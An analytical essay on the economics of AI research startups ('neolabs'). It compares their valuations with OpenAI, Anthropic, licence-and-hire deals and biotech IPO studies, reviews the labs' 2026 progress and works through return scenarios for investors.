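Vinod Khosla's fund invested in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion, when the company was more than three years old and had already published its first GPT model. Flapping Airplanes was valued at $1.5 billion when it was two months old. Even OpenAI's lower price seemed reckless at the time. Khosla told Fortune (2023) that the company was "almost impossible to diligence" because of its unusual governance, and that the cheque was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years. He also sent his fund's investors a letter of apology, admitting that the deal looked "foolhardy", according to Fortune (2026).

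Khosla's bet paid off. When OpenAI restructured, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, which values the company at about $500 billion, or 500 times its 2019 valuation. Khosla's return must be less than 500-fold, because OpenAI issued many more shares in between. A lab that starts at $5 billion, around the median on Etzioni's list, would have to reach $2.5 trillion to match OpenAI's rise.

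Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI. It announced funding rounds of $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, then released its Claude model in March 2023. It did not publish a valuation with either round, so its value before Claude's release is harder to establish.

Radical Ventures calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic raised a combined $5.3 billion before ChatGPT. About two thirds of that probably went to OpenAI after it had a product to sell, since subtracting Anthropic's $0.7 billion and OpenAI's first $1.1 billion leaves $3.5 billion.

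Anthropic is also a weaker precedent for most neolabs than it looks. Its founders continued with scaling, a method they had already seen work at OpenAI. Most neolabs are betting that scaling will fall short and a less proven method will replace it.

### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders of an AI startup without buying the company. A licence-and-hire deal of this kind usually has three steps:

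1. The larger company pays the startup for a licence to use its technology, but buys no shares.
2. It hires the founders and the researchers it wants.
3. The startup uses the licence fee to pay its investors, and sometimes its staff, for their shares. It keeps whatever is left to run a smaller business.

The larger company gets the people it wants without taking on the rest of the business, and it may avoid the regulatory review that a merger would face. Investors' preferred stock protects them in a sale, but a licence may not count as a sale under their contracts, so they may have to negotiate for a share of the fee.

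Character.AI's investors did well. Its founders, former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* reports that the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation six months later. Under the August 2024 deal with Google, investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in that round 17 months earlier, according to The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. They might have hoped for more, since the company had earlier discussed a $5 billion valuation with investors, according to PYMNTS.

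According to a report from The Verge that TechYes republished, employees also received cash for the shares they had already earned, and would receive the same price for the rest as they earned them. About 30 researchers moved to Google with the founders, and well over 100 people stayed. The company stopped training its own models and built its chatbots on open ones, such as Meta's Llama.

The employees also took ownership of what remained of the company, according to EM360Tech, which puts Google's total payment at $2.7 billion. That ownership turned out to be worth very little. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 1.3% of the valuation at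 which Google had paid the investors.

Inflection's investors probably did worse. Microsoft paid $650 million to bring over the founders and dozens of staff, according to The Express Tribune's *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI*. That is half of the $1.3 billion Inflection had raised (Etzioni gives $1.5 billion), so the payment alone could not have repaid all the investors, though the company may have had cash left. It is less clear what Adept's investors received when Amazon hired several of its founders.

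These companies resemble neolabs in their famous founders and their need for compute, but two of the three had products. Character.AI had its chatbots, and Inflection had released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023. Their founders left even though people were using these products, which suggests that a first product may not be enough to keep a lab independent. The amount raised also made a large difference to the outcome. Google paid about 14 times what Character.AI had raised, while Microsoft's payment, though larger than usual for a team, was only half of what Inflection had raised.

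### Magic Leap and Quibi

Etzioni also compares neolabs to two consumer companies that raised billions of dollars on their founders' reputations. Rony Abovitz had taken one company public before he started Magic Leap, which spent years developing a headset that overlays computer images on the real world. Quibi, a streaming service for short videos, was led by Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of Disney's film studio, and Meg Whitman, the former chief executive of eBay.

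Magic Leap is a reasonable comparison because it did years of difficult optics research before it had anything to sell, and outsiders could do little to judge its progress. It eventually shipped a working headset, but few people wanted it. A neolab that built a much better AI model would have less trouble finding customers, because businesses already spend heavily on AI. A neolab is more likely to fail because its idea doesn't work or because a frontier lab copies it.

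Quibi has much less in common with a research lab. It spent its money on programmes and advertising, and it needed no scientific advance to find out whether people wanted the service. Etzioni leaves out dot-com failures such as Webvan because they spent money on infrastructure and marketing instead of research. He should probably have left out Quibi for the same reason.

### Biotechnology

Biotech companies are the large group most similar to neolabs. Most spend years on research with little or no revenue, and larger companies buy many of the successful ones. Biotech companies list on the stock market early, so their results are public.

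Etzioni relies on a Bentley University study, *Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016* (Cleary, McNamee and colleagues, 2021). It followed 319 companies that were developing medicines when they went public, and paired each with a company from another industry that had gone public at almost the same time. Etzioni summarises the result as a failure rate above 50% and more than $100 billion of net value for shareholders, though both figures need some explanation.

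Most of the "failures" are companies whose shares did badly. By the end of 2016, 54% of the biotechs had a lower market value than on their first day of trading, but only 3.1% had gone bankrupt or into liquidation. Larger companies had acquired another 29.5%. Among the companies from other industries, 55% had lost market value.

The gain of more than $100 billion includes new money from investors. Cleary and colleagues found that shareholder value (market value plus dividends and share buybacks) rose by $132 billion, without subtracting the $101 billion that investors paid the biotechs for shares after the companies listed.

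| All 319 biotechs, in 2016 dollars | Amount |
|---|---|
| Raised before and at listing | $61 billion |
| Market value after the first day | $122 billion |
| Raised after listing | $101 billion |
| Final value, with dividends and buybacks | $254 billion |

The companies' final value was $93 billion more than all the money they had ever raised, the study's measure of net value created. The comparison companies created $411 billion by the same measure.

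The table also shows that about two thirds of the $93 billion gain had arisen by the end of the first day of trading, when the biotechs were already worth $61 billion more than they had raised. Much of that early gain went to founders and private investors. From then on, stock-market investors held or added $223 billion ($122 billion plus $101 billion) and ended up with $254 billion, a gain of only 14% after inflation.

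The study leaves out every biotech that failed before it could list. Private investors paid for those too, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds for neolab investors, who also buy before any listing. The median biotech was also worth only $237 million after its first day of trading, about a twentieth of the median valuation on Etzioni's list.

A smaller count suggests the pattern is typical. LifeSciVC's *Biotech IPOs* (2016) covered 159 biotechs that had listed since 2013 and were still trading. Of these, 57% were below their listing price and about one in six had more than doubled, but the group as a whole had gained value.

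#### The newest science had the highest prices

*Translational Science by Public Biotechnology Companies in the IPO "Class of 2000"* (McNamee and Ledley, 2013), an earlier Bentley study, is less reassuring for neolabs. It followed 46 biotechs that went public around the peak of the dot-com boom and sorted them by how mature their technology was, based on the amount of published research on it over time.

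| Technology at listing | Companies | Approved products by the end of 2010 | Average final value, compared with value at listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, such as genomics | 18 | 0 | 0.7 times |
| Growing or established | 28 | 17 | 1.2 times |

The companies with the newest science had the highest valuations before listing, averaging eight times the money they had raised. Ten years later, none of the 18 was still an independent company working mainly on its original technology. Five were testing medicines developed from it, five had switched to more mature products or technologies, and five had dropped it in a merger. Two had gone bankrupt, and a drug company had turned the last one into a research centre.

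Neolabs resemble those 18 companies much more than the other 28. But the group is small and comes from one unusual year, and many of the 18 worked on genomics, so the problem may have been specific to that field. Ten years is also a short time to turn a new science into an approved medicine. And the stock market fell so far in that decade that even these companies did better than the Nasdaq index.

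#### How trial phases release money

A new medicine normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests whether it is safe, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests for signs that it works and for the right dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group, and a regulator then decides whether the company can sell it. Each phase costs more than the last, so investors can wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next.

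Suppose the phases cost $10 million, $40 million and $200 million, and a drug has a 60% chance of passing the first, 35% the second and 60% the third. About one drug in eight passes all three. Investors who commit everything at the start spend $250 million per drug. If they instead stop after a failure, they always pay the first $10 million, but pay the $40 million only 60% of the time and the $200 million 21% of the time. That averages $76 million per drug, less than a third as much.

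This works only if a drug's trial phase predicts its success, and on average it does. The 46 companies had 36 products in trials or awaiting approval when they went public. McNamee and Ledley calculated from the past success rates of drugs at each stage that 11 of these should reach the market. By the end of 2010, regulators had approved 9, and 2 were still in phase 3.

Yet stock-market investors in 2000 seem to have ignored how many products a company had in trials and how far those products had got. McNamee and Ledley found no correlation between either measure and the company's valuation at listing.

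#### Why AI research has no equivalent

AI labs run tests all the time, but several things make trial phases more useful to investors than an AI benchmark:

- **Everyone answers the same question.** A regulator decides what a drug company has to show, and the company can't sell the drug without showing it. An AI lab chooses its own tests and can change them if the results are poor.
- **There is a long record.** Investors know roughly how many drugs that pass phase 2 go on to succeed. Nobody knows how often a method that works on a small AI model still works on one a thousand times larger.
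- **The target stays still for longer.** A drug competes with treatments that change over years. An AI result that looks impressive when a lab starts a project may be ordinary by the time it finishes.
- **Success has legal protection.** A patent usually stops competitors from copying an approved drug for years. A frontier lab can often copy a published training method within months.

A neolab and its investors could still agree on their own steps. A lab that wants to train models on less data might receive a first payment to show that it can train a small model on a tenth of the usual data, a second to repeat the result on a model ten times larger, and a third to try it at commercial scale. An outside evaluator could run the tests. Paying in stages would limit the investors' losses, but without a record of earlier attempts, they would still have to guess what passing each step was worth.

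Biotechs can also spread their risk over several drugs. Cleary and colleagues put the chance that a company would contribute to at least one approved product at 52%, far higher than the chance that a typical drug entering trials will be approved. A neolab can also try several ideas, but it may have enough compute to test only one at full scale.

### What is the base rate?

Three of the eight companies in the first table (38%) succeeded, but that rate is almost useless for estimating a new lab's chances because people remember these companies for how they turned out. If investors also backed 20 similar labs that closed without attracting much attention, the success rate was 3 in 28, or 11%. If there were 100 such labs, the rate was under 3%.

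Two of the three successes, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also not independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and also relied on scaling, so both companies would probably have failed if scaling had stopped working in 2021. In an estimate of how often new research ideas succeed, they are closer to one success than two.

The biotech study avoids this problem because it selected companies by when they listed, not by how they performed. It gives good evidence that a group of research companies can gain value even when most of the companies in it lose value. But it can't be used to estimate a neolab's odds, because its companies had already survived long enough to list and worked in a field with known failure rates.

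The AI cases do show that success is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both went from having no product to having one that customers wanted in less than five years. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to follow every research-first lab funded in a given period, including the ones that disappear. Leonis Capital's list of 119 neolabs would be a good place to start, because Leonis drew it up before anyone knew how most of the labs would do.

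## Where did these companies stand at the end of 2026?

Thinking Machines released four AI models in 2026, but in early December it still seemed to be trying to raise $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion and released nothing. None of the six companies below appears to have shut down, found a buyer or sold shares at a lower price than before.

Kate Clark named all six in her January report.

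| Company | Valuation in January 2026 | Latest known valuation | Money raised | Released | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | Not disclosed for July's deal | About $8 billion | Nothing | None reported |
| Thinking Machines | $12 billion | Seeking $40 billion, pre-money | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Tinker and four Inkling models | Sells access, amount not reported |
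| Reflection AI | $8 billion | $8 billion (May) | At least $2 billion | No product by May | None reported |
| Humans& | $4.48 billion | $4.48 billion (May) | $480 million | No product by May | None reported |
| Periodic Labs | Unclear | Unclear | At least $300 million | None reported | None reported |
| Inception | Unclear | Unclear | At least $50 million | Mercury models | None reported |

The May entries come from Etzioni's list in GeekWire, so they would not include anything those labs raised or released later in the year. The total for Safe Superintelligence is the $3 billion it had already raised plus Nvidia's reported $5 billion.

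Inception, which had raised the least, already had working models in 2025, while Safe Superintelligence, which had raised the most, had shown the public nothing. The size of a lab's funding is therefore a poor guide to how soon it will release something. But the two companies chose very different problems, so the comparison doesn't show that money slows research down.

### Thinking Machines gets a product

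For most of its first year and a half, Thinking Machines' main product was Tinker, a tool for adjusting existing models. On July 15, 2026, it released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* that the company had made headlines over the previous year mostly for its funding and its partnership with Nvidia.

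Inkling is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and modify it. It is also a mixture of experts, a model split into many parts of which only a few run at a time. It uses only about 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, which makes it cheaper to use. Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. That is more than Meta used for Llama 4 Scout, so Thinking Machines, unlike Flapping Airplanes, is not trying to avoid the need for data.

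The lab described Inkling as "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). It presented the model as something companies could adapt to their own work using Tinker.

Three more models followed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model that performed about as well as Inkling but has 276 billion parameters, a little over a quarter as many. Inkling 2 Small, released on November 5, is larger, with 594 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's improvement to more efficient pretraining and a large run of reinforcement learning, which included hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks.

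Frontier labs train their models in the same two stages, so Thinking Machines has made most of its progress by getting better at an established method, as Anthropic did. Its success so far is therefore weak evidence of whether the other neolabs' more unusual ideas will work.

Inkling 2 Mini, released on November 20, is more experimental. A language model normally passes each token through its layers (successive stages of calculation) once. Inkling 2 Mini runs 12 of its 24 layers three times, so it does more calculation per token without more parameters. With 26 billion parameters, it can run on a laptop.

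#### How good are the models?

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines the results of many tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. The scores and costs in this table come from two of its 2026 publications, *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* and *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*. Each cost is the average for one task in the index.

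| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | Google | 31 | $7.77 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 31 | $1.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | OpenAI | 28 | $0.15 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 20 | $0.59 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh) | Alibaba | 20 | $3.53 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | 13 | $0.20 |

Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points more than Inkling-Small, which had come out three months earlier. On a test of automated office tasks, it scored 46%, up from 5% for Inkling-Small. It also met half of the graders' criteria for long business assignments involving spreadsheets, presentations and memos, compared with a fifth for Inkling-Small.

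Some of this improvement comes from letting the model write much more before it answers. Inkling 2 Small produced about 150,000 tokens per task, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and each task cost almost six times as much. It also gave fewer false answers to factual questions, but mainly because it declined to answer more of them, according to Artificial Analysis. The share it answered correctly rose only from 32% to 34%.

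The best models are still far ahead. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, Inkling 2 Small scored 29%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

Thinking Machines' models compare well on price with Google's and Alibaba's, but not with OpenAI's. Inkling 2 Small matched Gemini 3.8 Flash for less than a sixth of the cost. But GPT-6 Luna came within three points of Inkling 2 Small for about an eighth of the cost, and beat Inkling 2 Mini for a quarter of the cost.

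The case for the looped design is stronger against models of a similar size. Inkling 2 Mini matched Qwen3.8 27B with about 2.8 times less compute and finished each task in 9 minutes instead of 38. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) says looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. But Artificial Analysis found that it used 38% more tokens than Qwen, so it saved compute by using less per token. The lab may have been comparing the model with a version that doesn't loop.

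#### Who would pay for them?

Open models from outside China have fallen behind Chinese ones, and Meta has put less effort into its open Llama models. Wheatley suggests that Thinking Machines wants to offer Western companies an alternative to cheap Chinese models. The lab first offered Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker and planned to release the model's parameters a week later, after outside safety tests. Artificial Analysis said the release would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China.

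That gives the lab a place in the market, but it faces strong competitors. The lab's own launch figures compare Inkling 2 Small with four other models on six tests of programming and AI research. Inkling 2 Small came second on four tests and first on none. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, beat it on four of the five tests where the lab gives scores for both.

An open model is also hard to make money from, because customers can download it and run it elsewhere without paying the company that trained it. Thinking Machines charges $0.30 for every million tokens a customer sends to Inkling 2 Small and $1 for every million the model generates. The company has not reported how much it earns from this or from Tinker. Still, it now sells its own model at a published price, which Etzioni would probably have to count as a product.

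#### Did the $5 billion round close?

There was no sign by early December that it had. On November 6, Стаценко reported that the lab was still preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation. *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a Chinese news brief from DoNews, says the company itself announced the start of the round on November 5. DoNews warns that an AI model wrote the brief, so this claim may be wrong.

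If the round closes on those terms, the post-money valuation will be $45 billion and the new money will buy 11.1% of the company. The shares will be worth about three times what investors paid in 2025, when the lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation.

The $40 billion figure is well above the lab's last completed valuation, but a fifth below the $50 billion it discussed in late 2025 (if both figures are pre-money). The lab had much less to show then. It has since released the Inkling models and secured a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, but it has also lost a third of its team.

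The two largest participants would also be existing investors. Nvidia invested in March, and Dina reports that Accel, which is in talks to lead the round, has been an investor since the seed round. As with Flapping Airplanes' October round, a new lead investor would be better evidence that the price is fair.

### Safe Superintelligence and the model that didn't appear

Safe Superintelligence published no research in its first two years. Its website had little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese article. When the lab announced Nvidia's investment in July 2026 and said its research had become "worth scaling", people began to expect a first model soon.

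The rumours grew quickly in August:

- Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides owns shares in the lab, said on a podcast early in the month that it planned to release its first model in August.
- On August 25, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wrote that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't say whose it was.
- On August 26, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Baker expected a launch by early the following week. It also described a University of Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an unnamed company and said it knew everything he had written in 15 years.

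Globes reports speculation that the lab had solved continual learning with a model that updates its parameters while it reads a document. Tandon and colleagues' 2025 model already did something like this, and the rumours include no measurements showing that the lab has gone further.

Only Baker's prediction was clearly about Safe Superintelligence. People connected Casado's post with the lab because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it, but the firm also invested in Thinking Machines and co-led Mirendil's seed round. Casado could have been describing a model from any of these companies, or from one his firm hasn't invested in. Baker knows Safe Superintelligence better than most people, but his firm benefits when others are excited about it.

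By early December, more than three months after Baker's date, the lab did not appear to have released a model, a paper or a public demonstration. The lab itself does not seem to have promised a date. In July it gave itself 12 months to increase its compute tenfold, so the research it wanted to scale up may not be finished until the middle of 2027.

The delay may mean that the lab is testing the model's safety, that the method works less well at a larger scale, or that the rumours were wrong. Globes also reports that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. But the lab has raised about $8 billion and has just over 50 employees, so he probably doesn't need more money from them soon and can more easily refuse.

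Without a published price for the July shares, outsiders can't tell whether the lab's value has risen since 2025.

### Reflection, Humans&, Periodic and Inception

There is much less public evidence about the other four companies in the table. Reflection AI raised its $2 billion to build an open model, which Thinking Machines is now trying to do too. If Inkling 2 Small was set to become the best open-weight model from outside China in November, Reflection had not yet released a better one. Reflection had at least as much money as Thinking Machines, so it may be taking longer or working on a model it isn't ready to show.

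Humans& and Periodic Labs are harder to judge because standard tests don't measure progress toward their goals. Humans& wants to build AI that helps teams work together, and such a system could score badly on an exam and still be useful. Periodic wants to automate scientific research. The best evidence of success would be a discovery that other scientists can confirm, which could easily take more than a year.

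Inception's main claim, about speed, is much easier to test, though its models have yet to match the best conventional ones on difficult work.

### The labs that came later

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs had no product in May, when Etzioni's list gave its valuation as $3.5 billion. The strongest published evidence for its approach is still V-JEPA 2, which Meta funded and can also use.

#### Mirendil

Mirendil launched in June 2026 with $200 million in funding and a valuation of about $1 billion. In November it announced another $1 billion in a round led by Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company did not disclose its new valuation but had been discussing $5 billion in September. At that valuation, shares from the June round would have risen about fourfold in five months.

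The company wants AI agents to do most of the practical work in AI research. On October 21 it reported that one researcher, working with agents, had trained a model from scratch in three and a half months. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code. Compute for the project cost less than $10 million, including the experiments and the agents' use of AI models.

This result is more useful than what most neolabs have published because it includes a cost and a time that other teams can try to beat. But it would be much less impressive if the model performed no better than last year's cheap models. Mirendil's research platform, Lor, runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside its own, so the company is paying two of the companies it hopes to compete with.

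Google invested in Mirendil and supplies it with cloud computing, an arrangement similar to Nvidia's deals with other labs. Mirendil has not disclosed any revenue.

#### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean started Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The lab is much better funded than Flapping Airplanes, in which Dean invested his own money while he was Google's chief scientist. Vinyals had publicly defended scaling nine months before Discovery Loop started. His move suggests that some founders of these labs don't think scaling has failed, but see a better opportunity outside a large company.

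On December 2 the lab announced a $1.2 billion seed round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, OpenAI's first venture investor. More than 200 individuals also invested. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* reports that the company did not disclose a valuation. The lab is worth $6 billion if the investors bought 20%, a typical stake for an early round, or $10 billion if they accepted 12%, as the January investors in Flapping Airplanes may have done.

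Discovery Loop's agents run experiments, study the results and use them to improve the lab's models and computer systems. The company wants to apply the same method to chip design, materials and medicines. It says its 43-person team has completed more than 5,000 of these automated loops. This shows that the system is running, but 5,000 tiny improvements could be worth less than one large one. The lab has begun showing early results to a small group of companies, which may become its first customers.

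Some newer labs are smaller and closer to selling a product. Noeri, which raised $110 million in November, adjusts the tools, instructions and models that a company uses for a particular task. Dina reports that a person approves every change. Noeri also wants to do scientific research, but it could sell its first service to businesses without waiting for a breakthrough.

### Why there were no obvious failures

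None of the six companies was reported to have closed or lowered its valuation during the year, but this is weak evidence that they are doing well, because a lab with plenty of cash can put off the share sale that would set a new valuation. Humans& raised $480 million in January 2026. If it rents 10,000 chips and has costs similar to those of the 24-person lab in the earlier example, the money will last about two years. Investors might not have to revalue it until 2028, even if its research is going badly.

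At least one smaller neolab, Prior Labs, has found a buyer in SAP. The deal, at more than €1 billion, was a success for a specialist company but would be a poor result for a lab that had already raised $2 billion.

The closest thing to a price cut was Thinking Machines' failure to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. No list of valuations includes it because no sale took place. Counting only completed rounds therefore makes prices look more resilient than they are, since labs that investors turn down keep their old valuations.

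### Did prices rise because of results?

Three labs sold shares, or discussed selling them, at much higher prices during 2026. The order of events gives some idea of why.

| Lab | Change in valuation | Public results before the new price | Public results afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | $12 billion to $40 billion (sought) | Tinker, Inkling and Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini |
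| Mirendil | About $1 billion to $5 billion (discussed) | None reported | A model trained mostly by agents |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.5 billion to $6 billion | None | None |

Thinking Machines has the strongest case that results raised its valuation, but investors began discussing $40 billion in September, two months before the jump to 31 on the index. Its newest model at the time was Inkling-Small, which later scored only 13. Mirendil was also discussing a $5 billion valuation before it published its training result, and Flapping Airplanes quadrupled its headline valuation without publishing anything.

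Investors may have seen the results early. Thinking Machines tested unfinished versions of Inkling 2 Small on a public coding service under another name, and a lab can show its investors far more in private. If investors did expect the improvement, the November scores suggest that their optimism about the model was justified, but the scores don't necessarily justify the price.

It is also possible that the labs' results had little effect on their valuations. Each of these labs gained money, chips or staff between its two valuations, and investors were eager to buy into the whole group. Prices for new labs also suggest this, because those labs have no earlier results to improve on. Flapping Airplanes announced $180 million in funding two months after it started. Less than a year later, Discovery Loop announced $1.2 billion four months after it started. Dean's reputation explains some of that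 difference, but Humans&, Ineffable and Mirendil also raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more within about a year of starting.

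## Can the group as a whole earn what investors have paid?

Investors could lose money on most neolabs and still do well overall, but probably only if one of them becomes nearly as valuable as OpenAI is now. If the most valuable one is eventually worth two or three hundred billion dollars, investors as a group will do little more than get their money back. Some investors could make a lot of money either way.

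### Etzioni's sum

In GeekWire, Etzioni adds up the valuations of his twelve labs and gets about $127 billion. He says that early-stage investors aim for ten times their money and that most of these labs will return nothing. If one winner has to make up for the other eleven, it must be worth ten times $127 billion, or about $1.3 trillion.

That is almost exactly OpenAI's valuation. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a November round that could grow to $20 billion. OpenAI took almost eleven years to reach that valuation.

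The tenfold target is too high for a whole group. Investors hope for ten times their money from a single startup because they expect many of the others to fail. Etzioni has already assumed that eleven of the twelve fail, so applying the tenfold target to the total investment counts those failures twice. A tenfold return on the whole group over eight years would be 33% a year, well above the 20% or so that venture firms usually advertise.

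But the calculation also leaves out dilution, which makes the target harder to reach. If the winning lab sells many more shares before it succeeds, today's investors might keep only half their original percentage, and the lab would have to be worth twice as much for them to earn the same amount.

| Return on the whole group | Winner's value, no dilution | Winner's value, if investors keep half |
|---|---|---|
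| Money back | $127 billion | $254 billion |
| 10% a year for 8 years | $272 billion | $544 billion |
| 20% a year for 8 years | $546 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Ten times | $1.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The two corrections nearly cancel out. An investor who wants 20% a year and expects to be diluted by half needs a winner worth $1.1 trillion, which is close to Etzioni's figure.

#### Does it matter which lab wins?

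The sum is exact only for an investor who owns the same percentage of every lab. That investor would have more than half their money in Project Prometheus and Safe Superintelligence, the two most expensive labs.

An investor who instead put the same amount into each of the twelve labs would need the winner's shares to rise about 52-fold to earn 20% a year. Because of dilution, a lab valued at $5 billion would have to reach a little over $500 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, starting from $32 billion, would have to reach $3.3 trillion. For most of the labs, the target is about half what the table shows.

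#### Will there be one winner?

If there were two or three winners, each could be worth less and the group would still earn what investors have paid, but there could also be none. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) revisited 14 startups that led the field in early 2024. Two years later, nine had stalled, judging by their valuations, while OpenAI and Anthropic were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An investor in all 14 would have done very well. But those two companies were already ahead in early 2024, and no neolab has a comparable lead.

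The losers may also be worth something, but even if all eleven repaid their investors in full, the winner's tenfold target would fall by only about a tenth.

A bigger problem is that the winner may not be on Etzioni's list. In *Is It a Bubble?*, a memo to clients of his investment firm Oaktree, Howard Marks (2025) quotes his colleague Bob O'Leary as saying that the gain on one winner can more than pay for the losers, provided the investor owns the winner. Lycos was an early leader in internet search and MySpace in social media, but Google and Facebook came later and won. Etzioni's list doesn't include Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean started three months after the list came out.

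### How much would the labs have to sell?

OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is 25 times its annualised revenue, which Deutscher puts at $50 billion. Applying the same ratio to neolabs gives a rough estimate of the sales they would need.

This illustrative calculation starts from a guess at the neolabs' total value, because there is no reliable figure. The valuations on Etzioni's list are a little over four times the money raised. At that ratio, the 40 or so labs that Radical Ventures counted would be worth about $170 billion and the 119 in the Leonis study about $400 billion, so $300 billion is a reasonable round number.

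At a valuation of 25 times revenue, labs worth a combined $300 billion need total revenue of $12 billion a year to justify their current price. They need about $52 billion a year to return 20% annually for eight years, and $120 billion to return ten times the price. Dilution would raise the revenue needed for either return.

Twelve billion dollars is 30 times the revenue Mistral disclosed, and few other neolabs have disclosed any. But a single successful company could earn that much. OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion within three years of ChatGPT's launch, according to Etzioni. The tenfold figure is more than twice OpenAI's current revenue.

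#### Is 25 times revenue a sound ratio?

A high ratio makes sense for a fast-growing company. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 77% in a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would take in about $67 billion over the next 12 months, and its valuation would be about 19 times that. Joshi and colleagues report that the most highly valued tenth of software companies trade at 15 to 18 times the next year's revenue, slightly below OpenAI's ratio, and the rest at 3 to 6 times.

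| Valuation divided by revenue | Typical of | Revenue needed to justify $300 billion | Revenue needed for ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | OpenAI in November 2026 | $12 billion | $120 billion |
| 15 | The most highly valued software companies | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| 5 | Most other software companies | $60 billion | $600 billion |

The top row is probably too generous for the tenfold target. Labs with $120 billion in sales would be growing more slowly than OpenAI is now, so investors would pay less for each dollar of revenue. AI companies also have much higher costs than most software companies. OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to a report in The Information that Deutscher cites.

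Some critics think even OpenAI isn't worth 25 times its revenue. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, points to price wars with Chinese open-weight models, doubts about OpenAI's revenue figures, a copyright ruling against AI developers and the risk of lawsuits over badly controlled AI agents. Marcus has criticised language models for years, and a few weeks after he wrote this, investors paid OpenAI the first $11 billion of its new round. But if he is right, neolabs would sell less, and investors would pay less for each dollar of sales.

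### Three ways it can end

Radical Ventures describes three outcomes for a neolab but doesn't say how likely each one is.

In the best case, a lab reaches the frontier, as Anthropic did. It would need tens of billions of dollars in funding, a distinctive research idea, a product that keeps gaining customers and a steady supply of compute. Radical expects this to get harder as more labs compete for chips and staff.

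In the middle case, a larger company absorbs the lab's people and technology. Investors may be paid well, or hardly at all if it hires the staff without buying the lab.

In the worst case, a lab runs out of money before it has a business. By then its valuation is too high for a modest sale. Its researchers leave for better pay, and nobody uses its work. Some labs may carry on as "zombies", still open but with little prospect of success.

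Suppose an investor puts the same amount into each of 100 labs valued at $5 billion. A lab that reaches the frontier ends up worth $500 billion, and dilution halves the investor's stake, so that investment grows 50-fold. Another 40 labs are absorbed and return exactly what the investor paid. The rest return nothing.

| Labs that reach the frontier | Investor gets back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 times the money |
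| 1 | 0.9 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 2.9 times |
| 8 | 4.4 times |

Being absorbed limits the losses, but almost all of the profit comes from the few labs that reach the frontier. To earn 20% a year for eight years, the investor needs about eight of them, a success rate of about 8%. Etzioni's estimate of one winner in twelve is the same rate, and it is less pessimistic than it sounds. If one in twelve of the 119 labs in the Leonis study became worth $500 billion, there would be about ten such companies, together worth four times as much as OpenAI.

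Joshi and colleagues at NEA would answer that a lab doesn't have to reach the frontier, since a large company may pay well for a specialised one, as SAP did for Prior Labs. That plan makes sense for investors who buy in cheaply. It would help investors in the labs on Etzioni's list much less, because matching those labs' combined valuation would take about a hundred sales at €1 billion each.

### Is it a bubble?

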